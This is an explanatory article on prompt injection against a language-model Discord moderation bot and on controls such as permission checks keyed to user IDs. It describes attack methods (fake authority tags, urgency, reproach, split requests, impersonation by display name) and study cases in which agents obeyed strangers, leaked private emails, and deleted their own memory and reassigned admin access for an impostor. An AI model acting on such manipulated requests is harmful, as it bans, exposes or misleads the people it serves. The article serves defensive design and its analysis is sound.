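# How chat messages can misuse an AI moderation bot's powers, and the controls that prevent it

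## How a chat bot with moderation powers works

A moderation bot is a program with its own account on a chat platform and powers over other accounts there. It can silence or remove people, post where most of them cannot, and read channels that most of them cannot open. Communities have run such bots for years. Older ones, such as MEE6 and Dyno, work by fixed rules and commands. A moderator types a command in its exact form, and the bot carries it out.

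Newer bots use a language model to interpret moderators' requests. When a moderator writes in ordinary English that somebody should be quiet for ten minutes, the model turns this into the matching operation, and the program around the model performs it. *Build an AI Discord Moderation Bot* (Grudzień, 2026) describes building one such bot for Quickchat, a company that sells chat agents. The bot has seven operations, from posting an announcement to banning a member. A bot of this kind has three parts: a language model, which produces text in response to text; an ordinary program, which sends text to the model and acts on its output; and an account on the platform, which has the moderation powers.

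Discord is a chat platform where communities run their own servers, each with its own channels and members. Programmers will also see servers called "guilds", as in Discord's *Guild Resource*. According to Discord, bots appear as users with an APP tag. They otherwise take part in conversations much as people do.

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running AI agents (language models with tools) that people message through chat applications such as Discord, Slack and WhatsApp. Its security guidance is written for a personal assistant with one trusted operator, but people also connect it to shared channels, and some of the documented flaws in chat agents come from this shared use.

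### A server with four people and one bot

In an example Discord server for players of a game, Ana is an ordinary member. Ben is a helper who greets newcomers and can time out disruptive members. Carla is a moderator, so she can also kick and ban people. Dev, an administrator, installed the bot. The server has an announcements channel, which everyone can read but few can post in, and a private channel for the moderation log, where Carla and her colleagues record their warnings, their reasons, and who complained about whom.

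The bot replies to anyone who mentions it. Dev has given it seven tools, a tool being an operation that the program offers to the model:

| Tool | What the program does | Permission the bot's account needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Posts a reply in the channel where the question came up | View Channel, Send Messages |
| Search history | Looks through earlier messages in channels open to the bot | View Channel, Read Message History |
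| Time out | Stops a member from writing or speaking for a set time, 28 days at most | Moderate Members ("Timeout Members" in the app) |
| Kick | Removes a member, who can return with a new invite | Kick Members |
| Ban | Removes a member and blocks any return | Ban Members |
| Announce | Posts in the announcements channel under the bot's name | View Channel and Send Messages in that channel |
| Read the moderation log | Fetches entries from the private log | View Channel and Read Message History in that channel |

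### Roles, permissions and role order

A permission on Discord is a single right, such as Kick Members. A role is a named set of permissions that the people who run a server assign to accounts, and every account also has a default role called @everyone. An account has all the permissions that its roles grant, combined.

Discord stores a set of permissions as one number, with one binary digit per permission. Kick Members has the value 2 and Ban Members the value 4, so a role with exactly these two has the number 6. Discord combines roles with a bitwise OR and tests for a permission with a bitwise AND. The invitation link in Grudzień's guide contains the number 1409017777174, which represents ten permissions, and a server owner who accepts the link grants all ten together. Grudzień chose them as the minimum for his seven operations. Dev's bot could do without at least two of them, Manage Roles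 and Manage Channels, because none of its tools manages roles or channel settings.

Individual channels can depart from the server-wide settings through what Discord calls overwrites. Discord applies overwrites for @everyone first, then those for specific roles, then those for a specific member. At each level, it applies denials before allowances. The private log uses one overwrite to deny View Channel to @everyone and others to allow it for the moderators' role and the bot. An account without View Channel can do practically nothing in that channel.

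Discord applies role allowances after role denials, so if one of an account's roles denies View Channel and another allows it, the account can see the channel, regardless of which role ranks higher. If Dev tries to keep his bot out of a channel by denying View Channel to one of its roles, the bot can still see the channel if any of its other roles allows it. Denying the permission to the bot's own account does keep it out, because Discord applies that denial after all the role settings.

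Until recently a bot also received the names and other details of channels that it could not view. Discord's *Change Log* sets 16 November 2026 as the date from which Discord hides these details from all bots. (A channel's name can give away a good deal by itself.)

Roles also have an order, with @everyone at the bottom in position 0. The order limits whom an account can use its permissions on, but doesn't add any permissions. A bot can kick, ban or rename only users whose highest role is below its own highest role, and it can assign only roles below that role. Grudzień therefore tells his readers to drag the bot's role near the top of the list, because a bot at the bottom cannot time out anyone, whatever its permissions. Dev has followed this advice, and the roles on his server, from lowest to highest, are @everyone, helper, moderator, bot and administrator.

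So Dev's bot can ban Ana, Ben and Carla, but not Dev. It can't time him out either, because Discord exempts server owners and holders of the Administrator permission. Dev probably never meant the bot to act against moderators. He could have put its role just below theirs without losing anything he needs, but that would protect only Carla and the other moderators.

### From the message to the action

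Suppose Carla asks the bot to ban an account that has been posting scam links.

Discord first sends the bot's program an event, a packet of data, over a standing connection called the Gateway. According to Discord's *Gateway Events*, the event for a new message contains the message, the server's ID, the author's member data, the accounts the message mentions and the type of channel. The program receives the text of Carla's message because she mentions the bot in it. The history search must also read messages that don't mention the bot, and for those the program needs the Message Content intent, one of the Discord settings that determine which data a bot receives.

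This packet contains the message text, which is whatever Carla typed, and event data, which Discord supplies. The event data include her roles and her user ID, a fixed number that identifies her account even if she changes her display name. Ana can type anything in a message, but nothing she types changes the user ID that Discord sends with it.

The program then builds the context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. This includes Dev's standing instructions, descriptions of the seven tools and Carla's message. It usually also includes earlier turns of the conversation, the message Carla is replying to, and perhaps search results. OpenClaw controls who may trigger the agent separately from what other text is included, and by default it passes on quoted replies and thread history unchanged. The context can therefore include text from people who never addressed the bot.

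The program may then drop Carla's user ID from the event data, keep it without showing it to the model, or write it into the context as a line of text. That line would identify the sender as a moderator, but Ana can type one just like it. Model providers separate the operator's instructions from users' messages, and models learn in training to give the operator's instructions more weight. Models tend to follow this training but don't always, and OpenClaw's guidance describes such instructions as "soft guidance only". Grudzień says of his own product, "The Agent cannot tell who is talking to it."

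Next the model emits a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its parameters. In Grudzień's build, a ban takes the target's user ID, an optional reason, and how far back to delete the target's messages, in seconds, up to 604,800 (seven days). Carla does not have to look up the ID, because Discord inserts it into her message when she picks the account from autocomplete. The model then copies it into the tool call.

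At this stage, the model has only written a few lines, and nobody has lost access to anything. It wrote them based on the text in its context, which includes a description of when to use each tool. Grudzień's description of the ban tool contains the condition "Use only when a moderator explicitly asks to ban a named member". This condition is sensible, but the model has only text to judge whether a moderator is asking.

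The program now turns the tool call into a web request to Discord. It adds the bot's token, a secret string that proves the request comes from the bot, to a header of each request, as Discord specifies. Grudzień's program inserts the token when it sends the request, so the model never sees it and cannot repeat it in a reply. This protects the token from theft but doesn't prevent misuse, because the program attaches the same token to every call the model makes. Someone who can influence those calls doesn't need to steal the token.

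Dev can add a permission check between the tool call and the web request. The check is ordinary code, outside the model, that allows or refuses each tool call. Discord does not require Dev to write one.

Finally, Discord itself checks that the bot has the Ban Members permission and that the target's highest role is below the bot's. If either check fails, Discord rejects the request with an error. Otherwise the ban takes effect, and Discord records it in the server's audit log with whatever reason the model supplied.

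### Whose permissions Discord checks

Suppose Ana asks the bot to ban Carla, the model complies, and Dev has written no permission check. The bot sends Discord the same kind of request as before, containing the bot's token, the server's ID, the target's user ID, and a reason. The request has no field for the requester, the person whose message started the bot's current run. Discord finds that the bot may ban people and that Carla's role is lower than the bot's, so it bans Carla. Discord would have refused if Ana had tried to ban Carla from her own account.

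Security engineers keep two ideas apart that are useful here. Authentication establishes who someone is; authorization settles what that someone may do. In Ana's case Discord authenticated both parties correctly, Ana when she logged in and the bot by its token. It also authorized the bot correctly. What nobody did was authorize Ana. And Discord was in no position to, because it cannot tell from the ban request that Ana had anything to do with it. Only Dev's program has both halves of the matter in hand, Ana's user ID from the event and the tool call from the model. If the program does not compare them, no one does. (How to divide the tools among the four ranks is a separate question, and it comes after this one.)

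Older bots could leave more of this to the platform. Discord lets the people who run a server enable or disable a bot command for specific users, roles and channels, so they can prevent Ana from using a ban command. Discord can also stop Ana from writing in a channel, but if she is allowed to write there, it cannot restrict what her messages may lead a model to do.

OpenClaw's guidance states that if several people can message one agent that has tools, "each of them can steer that same permission set". It recommends giving groups that do not trust each other separate installations with separate credentials. That suits a company with two departments better than a public server, where the members are strangers and the bot is meant to serve both Ana and Carla. Grudzień keeps the single bot and adds code that uses data from Discord to check whether the sender is an administrator. Both remedies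 enforce the permission boundary outside the model.

A permission check in code is reliable only if it uses the sender's true identity. *CVE-2026-27484 Detail*, an entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) public database of software flaws, describes a failure of this kind in OpenClaw's timeout, kick and ban functions for Discord. Up to version 2026.2.17, these functions took the sender's identity from the request's parameters instead of from trusted data about the actual sender, so a non-administrator could request these actions on servers where the operator had enabled them.

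Discord's check still limits what anyone can make the bot do. If Dev removes the Ban Members permission from the bot's role, no message can make the bot ban anyone, however the model behaves. But Carla then cannot ban through the bot either. Discord's *Server and Channel Management* notes that channel settings can restrict a bot that has broad server-wide permissions. Dev can therefore set tighter limits in particular channels, but each limit still applies to everyone who uses the bot there.

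### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. Hardy (1988) named it in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story that he describes as nearly true. The story is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to write to that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

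No part had malfunctioned. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, but no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. A program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy.

Dev's bot fits the description closely. Discord corresponds to the operating system and Carla's account to the billing file, and the bot has both Ana's limited authority as a requester and its own power to ban. The bot is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, because Ana's message can influence which tool the model calls as well as the target. The Tymshare user supplied only a file name, and the compiler's code determined what would happen to the file.

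Hardy also considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to amend the compiler for every new one. It could refuse the whole directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to declare whose authority it was using, which would have correctly blocked the request to write to the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a thing and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

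Dev could tell the model never to ban Carla, which would be the equivalent of the first repair. He would then need another instruction for Ben, and he would still be relying on the model to obey.

### Prompt injection and the attacker's aims

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the writer's instructions against the operator's wishes. The writer may not be the person making the request. Ana can address the bot herself, or she can plant instructions in material that the bot reads later, for example when it searches the chat history at Carla's request. In the second case, the requester, Carla, really is a moderator, and her request is harmless.

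OpenClaw's guidance describes most failures as simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." If Ana politely asks for a ban and gets it, the fault lies with a design that let a member's request reach the ban tool. The guidance also states that prompt injection remains unsolved even with strong standing instructions, and recommends that operators assume someone can manipulate the model and limit the damage this can do.

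A member might misuse Dev's bot to time out, kick or ban someone they have no authority over, either out of a grudge or to get a moderator out of the way before a raid. In Grudzień's build, the same tool imposes and lifts timeouts, so a member could also try to use it to lift a friend's timeout.

An attacker may also want the bot to post an announcement. A scam link that the server's own bot posts in the announcements channel reaches everyone and looks official, whereas one that Ana posts herself comes from a stranger, and Carla can quickly delete it.

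The attacker's remaining aim is to learn secrets, such as who reported whom, what the moderators wrote about a member, or what goes on in a private channel. This requires two tools. The attacker first gets the bot to search the history or read the moderation log, which brings the secret into its context, and then to post the secret in a public channel with the answer tool. Every member may use the answer tool, and it looks the most harmless of the seven.

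## Messages that claim authority, and how often models obey them

If Ana asks the bot to ban Carla and it declines, she loses only a few seconds, and she can reword the request under her own name as often as the server lets her post. She could also change her display name to Dev's, or plant instructions for the bot to read when it handles Carla's next request, but many attacks require only a message that gives the model some reason to treat what Ana wants as an order.

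### One sequence of text

The program sends the model a list of messages, each with a role. Dev's standing instructions have the system role, whatever people type has the user role, the model's earlier replies have the assistant role, and tool results have their own role. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this list becomes a single sequence, with special markers separating the roles.

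The model reads the sequence as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces tokens likely to follow. A role marker is part of the sequence, and it affects the output only because models are trained to favour the operator's instructions. No separate component blocks a tool call when the message that prompted it came from the wrong role.

Providers normally prevent users from typing the real markers. Ana can still type something similar, and the model has to tell the two apart statistically, as it does with all other text. She may not need to imitate the markers on Dev's server, because her messages and Carla's both arrive in the user role.

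### What the messages exploit

The simplest attack is to claim authority. Ana writes that she is a moderator, or that Dev has already approved the ban. Under Grudzień's tool description, the model should ban only when a moderator asks, and Ana's claim appears to meet that condition. Most people who make such claims on a server are probably telling the truth. If the program leaves out the event data, the model's context contains no evidence against her claim.

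Ana can also make the claim look like machine output, such as a configuration line, a log entry or a pair of official-looking tags. Ordinary software would ignore this as chat text, but a model learned from examples what system instructions look like, so text that resembles them can have some of their effect. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, warns of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A related trick, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", imitates the model's own reasoning. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but works against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

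Ana sends an urgent message saying that a raid is in progress, no moderator is awake, and an account is posting scam links every few seconds. Someone in a real emergency would send the same message, and the bot is there partly to handle such emergencies. A human helper could look at the channel or call Carla first. The model will make a similar check only if Dev has given it a suitable tool and it calls that tool before acting, but Ana's message gives it a reason not to wait.

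Reproach exploits models' training to be helpful and to respond to people in distress. Ana accuses the bot of an earlier mistake and tells it to make amends by lifting her friend's timeout. If the model apologises, the apology stays in context for the next turn and reads as an admission. Models tend to continue a conversation in the direction it has already taken, so Ana can use the apology to press her demand.

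Other requests look harmless because each covers only part of what Ana wants. To find out who reported her, she asks how many entries the moderation log gained on Tuesday, then which of them concern the trading channel, then how one of those begins. A model that judges each message separately may find no harm, because the harm comes from combining the answers.

All of these attacks are more likely to succeed if Ana keeps trying. A refusal often reveals which part of her message caused it, so she can remove that part and keep the rest. Even an unchanged message can succeed the second time, because programs usually run the model with some randomness in its choice of words.

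The technology company Cisco measured the effect of persistence on 15 commercial models by sending them about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 more as parts of longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The longer attacks reworded refused requests, split them up, adopted personas and escalated gradually. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7% of the single prompts and 24.7% of the longer attacks succeeded, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The rates were 3.6% and 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 18.1% and 73.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

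Not every model did worse against the longer attacks. Amazon's Nova Micro yielded to 30.9% of them, compared with 64.9% of the single prompts. Cisco's categories also included hate speech and specialised advice, so these percentages don't measure how often a model would misuse a ban tool. Dev can still take them as a warning that a model's answer to the first request is a poor guide to its answer to the tenth.

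### Six agents and twenty researchers

Collections of test prompts leave out most of what happens on a chat server. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test that was closer to a real server. Six OpenClaw agents were connected to Discord and email, and for two weeks twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave. Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it, and everyone else counted as a non-owner.

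These agents had far more power than Dev's bot. They could run any command on their own virtual machines and edit the files that held their instructions. Shapira and colleagues did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which rule out direct access to an agent's channels for untrusted people. The results therefore apply to an installation with very few safeguards, though a hobbyist could easily reproduce it.

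The study reports individual cases to show that certain failures can happen. One example is enough for that, and the team did not document every failed attempt. Readers therefore can't use the study to work out how often Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 obeys a stranger, or which of them is safer.

In the second case, a researcher who was not the owner simply asked Doug and Mira to run commands, list and transfer files, and disclose emails that might be private, all without their owner's involvement. The agents did most of what was asked. They refused openly suspicious requests, such as handing over their configuration files, but otherwise obeyed whoever wrote to them, even when the request had no clear purpose and did not benefit the owner. When Doug refused to arrange a meeting between a researcher and its owner, it disclosed the owner's private email address.

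Ash's disclosure in the same case took longer. A researcher's email to Ash had gone astray because of a technical fault, and he raised the problem on Discord. He rejected every remedy Ash proposed and accused it of a breach of privacy, for which Ash apologised. Then he wrote that time was running out and asked for a file listing every email since the day before, saying he could filter a list faster. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he also asked for the text of the emails, it sent him the contents of nine that were unrelated to him. He got all this through blame, urgency and a two-stage request, without posing as the owner.

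In the seventh case, Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in the public channel, and Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. Alex dismissed the offer and demanded more. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its stored memory, showed him what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the server. Shapira and colleagues trace Ash's compliance to the model's training to be helpful and respond to distress, and argue that the agent confused making amends with obeying.

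People could change what Ash was willing to do, but only within limits. Ash first offered to delete its whole memory file, but then refused and kept refusing under pressure from several people. It also promised to leave but could not, because only a server administrator could remove it, and nothing said in the chat changed that. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. After more than an hour, the owner told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it should kick anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

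Fake authority tags were much less effective. In the twelfth case, a researcher tried a fake system broadcast with an encoded part, an image containing instructions, fake configuration commands, and tags that imitated official privilege changes. The agent refused all of them, including more than 14 variations on the tags, and stated that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

This is encouraging, but the requests were bad in themselves, such as sending other agents' identifiers to an outsider, spreading disinformation and explaining how to hotwire a car. A model can refuse these whoever asks, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that the agent responded to the requests' content rather than their format or claimed authority. A request to ban a member has ordinary content, and it can be worded the same way whether it comes from Carla, who is allowed to make it, or Ana, who isn't.

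Refusals also don't always last. In one case, which used instructions in an outside document, Ash refused about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash had complied with all of them. In another case, Ash kept refusing to forge the sender of an email even after the request was reframed several times.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

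Model providers try to solve the problem through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, the processor setting that permits everything. It proposed giving the text a model receives different levels of privilege, as operating systems do with programs, so that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the more privileged source.

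*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that their version had three levels, and that they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflict between them. The model learned first from examples of the right answer and then from rewards based on human preferences. According to the same paper, which uses five levels, no earlier published recipe had gone beyond three or four. Others continue this work on current models, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for it. According to He and colleagues, OpenAI's published policy now ranks root, system, developer and user instructions and by default gives tool output no authority. Anthropic publishes a related order but states that it does not treat it as strict.

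This training helps Dev if his standing instructions forbid bans at a member's request and Ana writes that the rule no longer applies, because a well-trained model will usually follow Dev. But the training doesn't tell the model that Ana is a member, since it ranks kinds of source, and Ana and Carla belong to the same kind. Dev's program could take Ana's rank from the event data and write it into the system message. The model would then have her true rank from a source it is trained to favor, though it would still only tend to respect that source.

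The ranking also fails if the program labels text wrongly. He and colleagues tested attacks that make the program around a coding agent present untrusted text as a more privileged instruction. With no restrictions on what the agents could execute, the attacks achieved all 13 of their objectives on all six programs. The models received the hostile text under a trusted label, so obeying the ranking better would not have helped.

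OpenAI has recently trained an attacker alongside the defenders. GPT-Red, an internal model, looks for successful prompt injections by sending a message, observing the response and trying again. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that GPT-Red earns a reward for each valid failure it causes, while the models it attacks earn one for resisting and completing their original tasks. If they didn't have to complete the tasks, they could earn full marks by refusing everything. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against these attacks, has a sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injection attempts.

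OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a working system, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had built. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, but could not get it below that, the lowest price the system allowed. GPT-Red also got the agent to act as a confused deputy by cancelling another customer's order.

### Detectors and attackers who adapt

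Dev could also add a detector, a second model that classifies the main model's input or output as safe or unsafe. If the detector flags the text as unsafe, the program replaces the answer with a standard refusal. A detector is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change.

Published tests of such defences often produced excellent results because they used fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which change to suit each defence. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes messages, sends them to the protected model, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better messages. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but most failed over 90% of the time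 in these tests.

Adding defensive wording to the prompt gave hardly any protection against the adaptive attack. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for models with tools, fixed attacks against these methods succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A paragraph in Dev's instructions warning the bot about impostors would be the same kind of defence.

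Two defences that rely on special training did no better. Fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, and adaptive ones 96%. Against StruQ, the adaptive attack succeeded in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. Most of the attempts on these two defences imitated system-level prompts, which makes the result of the twelfth case in *Agents of Chaos* look less reliable. In that case, one researcher tried about 14 variations on a tag, far fewer than a search program can produce.

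The attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Detectors look for text that resembles an attack, but many of the successful messages read like routine office requests and presented the harmful act as another step required by some policy. A detector strict enough to catch these would also block many innocent messages. On Dev's server, it would have to flag requests for bans, which Carla makes as a normal part of her work.

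Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers some advantages that Ana lacks. The automated attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each try, and the team set no tight limit on computing power. Ana sees only what the bot does. But the human attackers succeeded even with limited feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time. A public server also has many members, and once one of them finds a wording that works, the rest can copy it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and Ana's first attempts will probably be unsophisticated.

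### Success rates in 2026

Providers now publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which reports that an attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. For Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company in that comparison, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%.

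Gray Swan, which ran this test, has since launched its own public tracker. According to iAfrica, it lists the attack success rate within 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later relative of the model behind Ash. Dev's choice of model therefore makes a large difference to how often attacks succeed.

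The Opus 5 card does not show OpenAI's sixfold improvement. It lists attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies may be right, because OpenAI's benchmark uses direct injections, while the card's figures are for indirect injections, where the hostile text is in material the model reads. Attackers also differ. Writing about training against attacks in general, Nasr and colleagues observe that it has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks improved during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. GPT-Red did improve during training, but the 0.05% is a score against GPT-Red, and Ana may think of an attack that GPT-Red did not use.

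How often attacks succeed also depends on where the model is working. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model, which runs Doug and Mira, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced this to 57.1%. They helped Opus 4.8 much more in a web browser, cutting the rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios.

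None of these environments is a Discord channel, and most of the tests concern indirect injection. A model has a general reason to disregard orders in a web page, which is not a legitimate source of them, but Ana's message arrives in the same role as proper requests. That suggests the published rates are too low for Dev's bot. However, skilled people and programs devised the attacks in these tests, and Ana may have no such skill, so the rates could also be too high.

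### A small rate and many attempts

Suppose a message from Ana has a 0.1% chance of getting a ban out of the bot. Let *p* be the chance of success on one attempt and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

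For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The chance of at least one success passes one half at 693 attempts. Fifty members who try twenty times each make a thousand attempts, which could happen in one evening on a busy server. Even at OpenAI's 0.05%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

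Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on that model, and the later system cards allow the same comparison:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | What independence would give | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
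| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | Over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% | Schneier on Security |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, probably because a published rate is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones but keep failing in the hard ones, so the overall rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts. If Dev's bot were immune to everything Ana can think of, more attempts would not help her.

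The formula holds *p* constant, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it. Dev's real risk over a thousand attempts could be above or below 63%, and he has no good way to find out which.

In a large public challenge in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time (Gray Swan, 2025). In another large public contest, this one on indirect injection, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The results appeared in March 2026 in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). Ana would need only one success to get Carla banned or post a scam link in the announcements channel. Carla would stay banned until somebody noticed and reversed the ban, and the link might deceive people before anyone deleted it.

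### What refusal training is worth

Refusal training makes casual misuse rare and slows determined misuse. If the program logs refused requests, Carla also has time to notice that someone has sent the bot forty strange requests in one afternoon. Every member may use the answer tool, so checking the requester's rank cannot prevent improper replies, and Dev has to rely partly on the model's judgement of the content. The model's resistance also matters when Carla's request picks up instructions that Ana planted, because Carla is a moderator and the rank check will allow the call.

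A model that obeys one message in a thousand is still not a permission system. SC Media quotes Cisco's researchers as concluding from their results that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". A permission check returns the same result for Ana's thousandth request as for her first, however she words it. If the check contains a mistake, Dev can find the faulty line and correct it, which he can't do with the model.

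However well a model resists false claims of authority, it needs the event data to know which claims are false. Without those data, it could refuse Ana only by refusing Carla too.

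## How the bot knows who sent a message

When Ana writes to the bot, Discord sends her text along with her user ID, username, display name and role IDs. She may also claim an identity in the text. Dev has to choose which of these his program will use as a key, the value it checks against its record of who may do what.

### Six possible keys

| Key | Who can change it | How it reaches the program |
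|---|---|---|
| Claim in the text | Whoever writes the message | As message text |
| Display name | Its holder, at will; other people may use the same one | As event data |
| Username | Its holder, but two accounts cannot have the same one at once | As event data |
| Role name | Anyone who may manage that role; two roles may have the same name | Not with the message; the program looks it up from the role ID |
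| User ID | Nobody | As event data |
| Role ID | Nobody, though people who may manage the role decide who has it | As event data, for messages on a server |

The model always sees the claim, but it sees the others only if the program writes them into the context.

A good key for identifying senders has to come from the platform and have a value that the platform chose. Discord supplies the event data, and Ana can't forge it, but she does choose her own display name. If she renames herself Carla, Discord correctly reports the sender's display name as Carla, so the bot can't rely on that name to tell who sent the message.

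Usernames are better than display names because two people cannot have the same username at once. But when someone changes their username, somebody else may get the old one. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) point out in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that on Telegram, an operator who trusts a username ends up trusting whoever claims it next. The platform can also change how its names work. When Slack (2017) reworked usernames and display names, it kept the name field but warned developers that users' behaviour might change enough to make their apps outdated. A program that relied on the old names could have kept running without an error.

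Role names are also unreliable, because some servers run a bot that lets members create a coloured role with any name they choose. Ana might call hers "moderator", and a program that checks role names would then treat her as one. Comparing role IDs prevents this, because Ana's new role has a different ID from Carla's.

### An ID in the context

Dev could have his program write the sender's user ID above each message and list the moderators' IDs in the standing instructions. The model could then distinguish between two people called Carla, detect when someone has changed their name but not their ID, and correctly explain why it is declining a request.

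However, nothing forces the model to compare the IDs, and the program receives the same tool call whether or not the model compares them. Ana can also type Carla's ID in a message, because anyone on Discord can copy a user's ID after turning on developer mode in the settings. An ID in the text of a message is therefore no better proof of who sent it than a name.

To limit what happens, the program needs a copy of the requester's ID that the model cannot alter. It can store one when the event arrives and use it when the tool call comes back. The ban tool should have no parameter for the requester's identity, because the model would fill it in. (CVE-2026-27484, the flaw in OpenClaw's moderation functions, came from trusting a parameter of this kind.)

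### A copied name in a new channel

The eighth case in *Agents of Chaos* describes a researcher who impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash in two channels, using the same display name in both. The researcher had repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and said such matters were for its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to Chris and tried again in the same channel. Ash saw that the user ID had not changed and refused.

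Still using the name Chris, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. Ash's context there did not include the earlier conversation or its warnings about this person. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with a request to shut down and deleted the files that contained its memory, its tool settings, its character and its records of people. The researcher also changed Ash's name and had it reassign administrative access.

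To prevent this, Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions along with the display name, so that the agent can check it against the sender's ID in every channel. Ash probably recognised the impostor the first time only because the conversation had already linked that ID to someone other than Chris. Shapira and colleagues call their remedy partial and note that it depends on a platform with fixed IDs. It also relies on the model to compare the IDs.

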